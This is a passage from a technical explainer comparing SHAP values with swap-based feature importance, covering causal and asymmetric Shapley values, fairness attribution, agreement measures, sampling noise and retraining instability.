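Even a correct estimate of total effects should often disagree with ordinary SHAP. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, point out that interventional SHAP can represent only direct effects, because it fills in the absent features without regard to the features held fixed. A method that includes effects through mediators therefore measures a different quantity.

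Their alternative keeps the Shapley formula but redefines v(S) as the average prediction after setting the features in S to the person's values and letting the change affect everything downstream. In this section's example, Ana's score is 2 and the average score is 0.6. Setting income to 1 raises the average record from 0.6 to 0.8, which gives v = 1.8. Setting the record to 1 leaves the average income at 0.5, because the record does not affect income, and gives v = 1. Averaged over both orders of adding the features, income gets (1.2 + 1.0)/2 = 1.1 and the record gets (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3.

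An earlier method, asymmetric Shapley values (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019), instead changes the orders in which features arrive. It uses only orders in which known causes come before their effects, and fills in absent features as conditional SHAP does. Income must therefore arrive first, and it gets the whole indirect effect.

| Method | Income | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 1.00 | 0.40 |
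| Conditional SHAP | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Causal Shapley values | 1.10 (1.00 direct, 0.10 indirect) | 0.30 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 1.20 (1.00 direct, 0.20 indirect) | 0.20 |

Each row sums to 1.4, the difference between Ana's score and the average. Scores from the two-feature swap don't have to add up to a fixed total, so adding mediators can raise one feature's score without lowering any other.

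If income and record were correlated only because a steady job improved both, changing income would not change the record. Causal Shapley values would then match interventional SHAP, while conditional SHAP would stay the same. Heskes and colleagues show the difference with bike rentals on two days at about 13°C, one in October and one in December. Interventional SHAP explained the two predictions almost identically, mainly by temperature. Causal Shapley values also gave credit to the season, so their explanations differed between the cool autumn day and the mild winter day.

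Asymmetric Shapley values can produce a jump like the one for sex in the Student data. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census income data and required age, sex, native country and race to be added before the other features, in any order among themselves. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours. About 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy could be attributed to sex. This result is better evidence of an indirect role than the Student ranking, because the causal assumption is modest and a feature doesn't get more credit just because more features come after it.

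The assumed order can still matter too much. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent, balanced inputs is 1. If the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4. The asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2 if the first input is assumed to come before the second, even with no causal effect between them. Causal Shapley values do not change. Frye and colleagues themselves warn that incorrect causal assumptions would cancel out the benefits of the asymmetric method, and advise having a domain expert check the assumptions.

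Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, object to both methods. In their example, the season affects rain and sprinkler use, which make a pavement wet. A model uses the sprinkler and the wetness to predict whether the pavement is slippery. Interventional SHAP gives the season no credit. Asymmetric values give it all the credit, although turning off the sprinkler would also change the prediction. Causal Shapley values divide the credit, so a feature can lose importance simply because the analyst included one of its effects.

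Shapley Flow assigns credit to the links between features. It removes a link by computing the downstream feature from the upstream feature's old value, then averages the effect of restoring the link over the possible sequences of updates. A feature's importance is the sum of the credit on its outgoing links. This sum combines direct and indirect influence, but computing it requires a causal graph of all the inputs.

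The like-for-like comparison for the two-feature swap would be mean absolute causal Shapley values with the same causal order, because both are meant to measure total effects. Causal Shapley values can also be split into direct and indirect effects. The package described in *shapr* (2025) calculates them in R and Python. Users supply at least a partial causal order and state which groups of features have an unmeasured common cause. Before this comparison, the swap should be corrected by drawing each mediator from the values it would be likely to take after the feature changes.

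### Reliance on a feature and unfairness

These methods measure how much a model relies on a feature, which cannot establish that the model is unfair. Openja and colleagues call a model biased if it depends on features with high swap scores. By this definition, almost any useful model is biased. The length of a phone call counts as bias-inducing in the Bank data because it is a strong predictor, even though its swap score doesn't measure how the model treats different groups of people.

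A measure of group disparity has to compare groups. In *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2020) measure bias by the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of a model's outputs for different groups. They attribute that bias to individual features using explanations such as SHAP values. One way is to compare the distribution of a feature's SHAP values among men with the distribution among women.

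Suppose the bank's applicants are half men and half women, and its linear score also subtracts 0.5 for part-time work. The figures below follow from the definitions and use interventional SHAP.

| Feature | Weight | Men with value 1 | Women with value 1 | Mean absolute SHAP | Distance between men's and women's SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 60% | 40% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Record | 1 | 60% | 60% | 0.48 | 0 |
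| Part-time work | −0.5 | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 0.30 |

On average, men score 0.7 higher than women. The model relies on the record about twice as much as on part-time work, but the record contributes nothing to this gap, while part-time work contributes almost as much as income does. If the model gave sex no weight, swapping the sex feature would not reveal the gap.

Even a gap between groups does not show whether the model is unfair, because fairness can depend on what caused the gap. Frye and colleagues simulated two sets of college admissions. In the first, the college admitted 62% of men and 38% of women, only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In the second, men also benefited from referrals missing from the data, and the rates were 64% and 36%. The gaps are almost the same, but if applicants choose their departments freely, someone might accept the first and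 object to the second.

Ordinary Shapley values could not distinguish the two datasets, since every feature had a nonzero value in both. Frye and colleagues therefore required department to be added before gender, the reverse of the causal order. Gender's value then measured only what it added once the department was known. It was close to zero in the first dataset and clearly above zero in the second.

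This test works only after someone has decided that department choice is a fair reason for a difference, and no one can decide that from a feature ranking. Openja and colleagues similarly argue that domain experts should make the final judgement. They note that car insurers may charge men more because men have more accidents, and that some US admissions programmes had lawfully considered race to promote diversity. Their method is meant to give experts a list of features to examine, but its ranking should not determine which ones to remove.

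## What do other comparisons find, and how much disagreement is noise?

Other studies' findings range from close agreement to top features that match little more often than chance. The results differ partly because the studies change the inputs and measure agreement in different ways. Noise also contributes, because both rankings are estimates that can shift with the rows used, the random draws and the training run.

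### Multiplying a feature's values

In 2023, Dineen, Kridel and colleagues compared SHAP with a score based on scaling in *Unified Explanations in Machine Learning Models*. They multiplied one feature's values in the test data by several factors between 0 and 2, measured the model's accuracy each time, and averaged the results, giving the most weight to factors near 1. The feature's score is the gap between this average and the original accuracy, divided by the sum of these gaps for all features. In their example, accuracy is 0.96 on the unchanged data and averages about 0.86 after scaling, a gap of about 0.10. For a two-valued feature, the factor instead changes how many rows have the value 1.

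They used cosine similarity to compare these shares with each feature's share of the absolute SHAP values. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional and 0 when no feature scores above zero on both.

| Dataset | Neural network | Logistic regression | Random forest | Nearest neighbours | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (4 features) | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
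| Wine (13) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer (30) | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Census income (14) | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Dineen and colleagues read these figures as moderate to high agreement, but cosine similarity can be high even when two methods agree little. Two long lists of unrelated random numbers, evenly spread between 0 and 1, have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. A dominant feature can also keep the similarity high when the methods disagree about the rest. If one method scores four features 10, 3, 2 and 1 and the other scores them 10, 1, 2 and 3, the cosine similarity is 0.96 but the Spearman correlation is 0.2.

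They also compared the top ten features using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Every model scored above 0.5, with a mean of 0.84. On the wine data, a score above 0.5 was guaranteed, because two sets of ten features out of 13 must share at least seven, which gives at least 7/13, or 0.54. The same score would be much stronger evidence of agreement on the breast cancer data, where two random sets of ten would score about 0.2 on average.

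The performance measure sometimes mattered more than the model. For nearest neighbours on the census data, the cosine similarity was 0.90 when the scaling score used accuracy and 0.26 when it used precision, even though the model and its SHAP values were the same.

Scaling also makes the score depend on a feature's units. Multiplying 20°C by 1.5 gives 30°C, but multiplying the same temperature in kelvin takes it from 293 to 440, which is 167°C. If a model made identical predictions from Celsius and kelvin data, its SHAP values would be the same for both, but its scaling scores could be very different. Shuffling avoids this because it uses only values already in the column.

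### Adding noise to tree models

Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*, found much less agreement. They compared two rankings of the features for each row. For the first, they added random noise to each feature in turn and chose the one that produced the largest average squared change in the prediction. At each later step, they chose the feature that produced the largest change when disturbed together with those already chosen. The second ranking sorted the features by the size of their SHAP values.

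The models were single decision trees and boosted ensembles of up to 40 trees. The noise was normally distributed, with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 1 times that of the feature. This table gives the share of rows for which both methods ranked the same feature first.

| Dataset | Chance | Single tree, noise 0.1 | Single tree, noise 1 | Ensemble, noise 0.1 | Ensemble, noise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
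| Red wine quality | 9% | 33% | 42% | 13% | 39% |
| California housing | 13% | 50% | 71% | 19% | 57% |
| Parkinson's voice recordings | 6% | 40% | 76% | 14% | 37% |

Even with a single tree, the best case, the methods ranked the same feature first for just under 76% of rows. With an ensemble and small noise, they agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance on the wine data.

Sampling noise cannot explain these figures. An ensemble's output is a sum of leaf values, so the expected squared change depends only on how likely the disturbed row is to reach each pair of leaves. Because the noise in each feature is independent, that probability is a product of one normal probability per feature and can be calculated directly. SHAP's algorithm for trees is also exact, so the two methods do rank the features differently on the same model.

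The main reason is probably that small noise moves a feature only to nearby values, while a SHAP value also depends on the predictions for very different rows. If a tree splits applicants at an income of $50,000, a change of a few thousand dollars almost never moves someone earning $90,000 across the threshold. Larger noise moves more applicants across it, and agreement rose with the amount of noise in every case.

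These feature rankings are also for single rows. Averaging over rows could remove some of the disagreement, so the figures do not apply to the global rankings that Openja and colleagues compared, or to the close match that Parr and colleagues found on the rent and bulldozer data.

Gajewski and colleagues found neither method clearly better. When they removed the top-ranked features and retrained the models, removing the features SHAP ranked highest hurt performance more. When they randomised the top-ranked features instead, the methods did about equally well on two datasets, and the noise ranking did better on the housing data.

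### Four measures of agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists what they would count as disagreement between two explanations. Most mentioned different top features (21 people) or a different order among them (18), and 16 mentioned the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. All but one said that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. Krishna and colleagues turned the answers into six measures, two of which also check whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. The other four apply to importance rankings:

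- Top-k overlap is the fraction of the top k features that the two rankings share.
- Exact rank agreement is the fraction of the top k features that have the same position in both.
- Pairwise agreement is the fraction of all pairs of features that both rankings put in the same order.
- Spearman correlation is based on squared rank differences.

Suppose the bank's model has six features, and SHAP ranks them income, record, age, loan size, savings, guarantor. Swap ranking A is record, age, income, loan size, savings, guarantor. Swap ranking B is income, record, loan size, savings, guarantor, age.

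| Measure | SHAP and A | SHAP and B | Average for random orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 overlap | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Exact rank agreement, top 3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Pairwise agreement | 13/15 = 0.87 | 12/15 = 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 − 36/210 = 0.83 | 1 − 72/210 = 0.66 | 0 |

A has the same top three features as SHAP, but all three are in different positions. B matches SHAP's first two positions but moves age from third to last. A is closer to SHAP on three of the measures, but B is closer on exact rank agreement. B is also the better match for a bank that acts only on the top feature.

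The four measures also have different scales. Krishna and colleagues compared KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs of the model being explained near one case. For an image classifier, exact rank agreement was 0.85, Spearman correlation 0.90, pairwise agreement 0.93 and top-k overlap 0.95. The pairwise figure is higher than the Spearman correlation, but it falls to 0.86 when rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1.

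Correlating the raw scores can produce an even sharper conflict. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two lists have a Pearson correlation (the ordinary correlation between two lists of numbers) of 1.00 but very different ranks. In another, the Pearson correlation is −0.83 while the Spearman correlation is 1.00. The second case arises because the paper ranks features by magnitude, regardless of sign, so it cannot happen with mean absolute SHAP, which is never negative.

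The model that looks most stable can also depend on how much of the ranking is compared. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings of 47 features across 190 pairs of training runs. Over all the features, a linear model was the most consistent, with a mean Spearman correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for tree ensembles. But the tree ensembles had the most consistent top five, with Jaccard similarities of 0.76 and 0.80. Their correlations over the full ranking were lower because many features had almost no importance, and the order of those features was mostly noise.

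### Sampling noise on a fixed model

A difference between two methods means little if it is no larger than the difference between two runs of one method. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) illustrates this with LIME by grouping a numeric feature's values into bins. The rankings before and after binning had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.986, while two runs on the unchanged data with different random seeds had a correlation of only 0.944. The binned and unbinned runs shared a seed, which removed most of the random variation from that comparison. The result therefore shows that binning affected the ranking less than changing the seed did, but not that binning makes LIME more stable.

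SHAP has the same problem when software samples the orders in which features are added. Goldwasser and Hooker reran this kind of calculation on breast cancer data. The ranking of the top five features contained at least one error in 80% of runs with the basic sampling method and in 24% with KernelSHAP.

They offer a test for how many of the top ranks to trust. It compares the first feature with the second, using the estimated variance of each SHAP value. If the difference is significant, it compares the second with the third, and so on until a difference is not significant. Each comparison uses half the permitted error rate α. If K differences are significant, the first K features are in the correct order with probability at least 1 − α. The test needs no further correction for the number of comparisons because it stops at the first difference that is not significant.

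For a neural network trained on German credit data, the median number of verified ranks rose only from one to two, even when Goldwasser and Hooker allowed an error rate of 20%. Many applicants had one verified rank or none.

More sampling helps, but close scores need a lot of it. To separate two features, each needs about

n = (t / gap)² × (sum of the two variances)

sampled orderings, where t is the significance threshold. If two SHAP values differ by 0.01 and each feature's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.2, a threshold of 1.96 requires about 3,070 orderings per feature. Halving the gap quadruples the number. Anyone who wants a second run to give the same order needs twice as many again, because both runs contain noise. Goldwasser and Hooker's RankSHAP algorithm saves time by resampling only the features whose order is still unclear near the top.

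Computing SHAP values exactly removes this noise, but the ranking still depends on which rows the analyst averages over. Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, drew 1,000 samples of 50 rows from bike-rental data and ranked the features of one fixed model on each. In 69% of the samples, the features ranked in the same order, with working day above month. In another 29%, those two features swapped places.

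Their method gives each feature a range of possible ranks:

1. For every pair of features, take the difference between their absolute SHAP values in each row, and test whether the average difference is above or below zero.
2. Adjust the significance levels for the number of tests, for example with Holm's method, which sets the strictest threshold for the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step.
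3. Set a feature's best possible rank to 1 plus the number of features significantly above it.
4. Set its worst possible rank to the total number of features minus the number significantly below it.

Suppose the tests show that income and record both rank above age and loan size, but cannot separate income from record or age from loan size. Income and record each get a rank range of 1–2, and age and loan size each get 3–4. With a chosen probability, such as 90%, all the ranges contain the true ranks at the same time. A feature's true rank is the one the same model and method would give it with unlimited data.

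In most of Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, the ranges were correct almost 100% of the time when the target was 90%, so they are wider than necessary. They can fail when a few rows have extremely large values. Features with no importance also get wide ranges. In one dataset, 31 of the 118 features scored exactly zero, and each could have held any of the bottom 31 places.

### Noise in repeated swaps

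Both procedures work on a row-by-row swap score because it is an average. An analyst can shuffle each feature many times, treat each shuffle's score as one observation, and test the differences between features. But if every shuffle uses the same rows, the tests account only for the randomness of shuffling. A thousand shuffles of 30 rows can give a very precise score for those rows that is still a poor estimate for the wider population. Neuhof and Benjamini instead average the shuffles within each row first, then treat the rows as the observations.

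Output-distribution scores need more care, because a distance cannot be negative and random errors therefore don't cancel. The bank's four applicants show the effect. There are six ways to select two of them for an opposite-value swap of income, and the Wasserstein distances are:

| Applicants swapped | Distance |
|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.21 |
| Ana and Carla | 0 |
| Ana and Dev | 0.095 |
| Ben and Carla | 0.095 |
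| Ben and Dev | 0 |
| Carla and Dev | 0.21 |

Income is balanced and independent of the record, so the score would be zero with unlimited data. The six distances average 0.10, and more repeats would only make the analyst more confident in that wrong number.

Pooling the outputs from all six swaps before measuring the distance fixes this. Each of the four probabilities makes up a quarter of the pooled outputs, as it did before the swaps, so the distance between the pooled and original outputs is zero. Pooling removes the noise from choosing which rows to swap, but not the noise from having few rows, which the analyst can estimate by resampling the rows with replacement and repeating the whole calculation.

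### Retrained models

Everything so far concerns one trained model. Retraining can produce an equally accurate model that relies on different features. Both methods' rankings may then change but still agree with each other.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete for a whole class of such models if two models in the class rank some pair of features in opposite orders. A ranking is faithful if it follows the importance scores of the model it describes, stable if it is the same for every model in the class, and complete if it orders every pair of features. When two models disagree about which of two features is more important, a faithful ranking must either order the pair differently for each model, which makes it unstable, or leave the pair unranked, which makes it incomplete.

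The theorem applies to SHAP, permutation importance or any other score, and its important assumption is that the two opposing models exist. Caraker and colleagues show that they do when the features are interchangeable, meaning that exchanging the two columns leaves the joint distribution of the features and the outcome unchanged. If exchanging A and B in a trained model gives another model in the class, that model is equally accurate and has the two importance scores reversed. If the training procedure also treats the columns alike, each order is equally likely.

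Real features are rarely interchangeable, even when they are highly correlated, so how often their order reverses has to be measured. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. Two measures of the largest cell nuclei, worst perimeter and worst area, have a correlation of 0.98. Their order by mean absolute SHAP reversed in 48% of cases, close to the 50% expected if the order were random. (Another table in the paper gives 44.8%.) But mean area and mean concave points, with a correlation of 0.82, reversed in only 2%, because one was clearly more important. A large loan dataset had no unstable pairs, despite correlations of up to 0.86.

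The 48% reflects different data splits as well as retraining, because each model had its own training and test rows. The share of the 435 pairs that reversed in more than a tenth of cases fell from 37% to 23% when the split was fixed. The remaining variation arose because the training software used a random 80% of the training rows for each tree. With the split fixed and no subsampling, all 50 models were identical.

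In a separate control, Caraker and colleagues compared the effect of retraining with SHAP's own sampling noise. They ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one neural network, each time with a different random background of 50 rows, and 11% of pairs were unstable by the same standard. With 200 background rows, 4% were unstable. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% were unstable, so for these networks retraining caused far more instability than sampling.

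Caraker and colleagues also compared SHAP with permutation importance across retrained tree models. SHAP had 180 unstable pairs (41%) and permutation importance had 396 (91%). Of the 180 pairs unstable under SHAP, 175 were also unstable under permutation importance, which they take as evidence that correlation between features causes the instability in both. This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because with 91% of all pairs unstable under permutation importance, about 164 of the 180 would overlap by chance. The correlation of 0.46 between the two methods' reversal rates is better evidence of a common cause. None of these figures measures how often the two methods agreed on any one model.

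In a survey of 77 public datasets, 52 (68%) had at least one pair of correlated features whose ranking order reversed in more than a tenth of 20 retrained models. The survey counted any correlated pair, including those near the bottom of the ranking, although the paper's introduction describes the result as a change in the most important feature. Counting any pair partly explains why the rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

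Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 models and reporting a tie where the order remains unclear. On simulated data, averaging over 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%, but on the breast cancer pair, averages of 25 models still reversed in 30% of cases. They report no reversals for averages of 50, but they had only 50 models, so if each model was used once, there was only one average and nothing to compare it with.

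A stable average order also doesn't mean that a single model will rank the features that way. The test for a stable pair divides the mean difference in importance by its standard error and requires a result of at least 1.96. With 25 models, a pair can pass when the mean difference is only 0.39 times the standard deviation between models. If the differences are normally distributed, about 35% of individual models would still put that pair in the opposite order.

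Retraining can also change how well the methods agree. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained neural networks with a penalty for disagreement between two explanation methods. On housing data, agreement between two methods, at least one of which the penalty did not cover, rose from 56% to 79%, though the models lost some accuracy. A correlation measured on one model may therefore depend as much on that model as on the methods.

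### A fair test

A fair test has to keep these sources of variation apart. The following procedure combines the methods above.

1. Train one model and keep it fixed. Use held-out rows, and explain the same output with both methods, either log odds or probabilities.
2. Match the two calculations. Use the same rows as SHAP's background data and as the source of replacement values, pair interventional SHAP with an ordinary shuffle or conditional SHAP with a conditional swap, and use absolute changes in both or squared changes in both.
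3. Calculate SHAP exactly where possible. Otherwise, keep sampling until a second run gives nearly the same ranking. Repeat each swap many times, and pool the outputs before measuring a distance between distributions.
4. Calculate a range of ranks for every feature under each method. Count a pair as a real disagreement only if both methods order it with confidence and the orders are opposite.
5. Measure how well each method agrees with itself. Split the rows in half, and compare the two SHAP rankings and the two swap rankings. Then compare SHAP on one half with the swap on the other.
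6. Choose the agreement measure before looking at the results, and compare it with random orderings. With five features, a random ordering has a 4% chance of a Spearman correlation of 0.9 or higher, and no lower threshold keeps the chance below 5%.
7. Repeat everything on several retrained models. Report the agreement between methods within each model separately from the agreement between models within each method.

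Step 5 gives a rough ceiling for the comparison. Under a formula Spearman proposed for noisy measurements, the correlation between two methods can't be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their correlations with themselves. If SHAP's rankings from the two halves of the rows correlate at 0.9 and the swap's at 0.6, the ceiling is √0.54, or about 0.73, so a measured correlation of 0.7 would be close to the best possible result. If each method reproduced its own ranking almost perfectly, a correlation of 0.7 would mean that the methods really do order some features differently. The formula assumes independent errors, which is why the SHAP and swap rankings in that comparison come from different halves of the rows.
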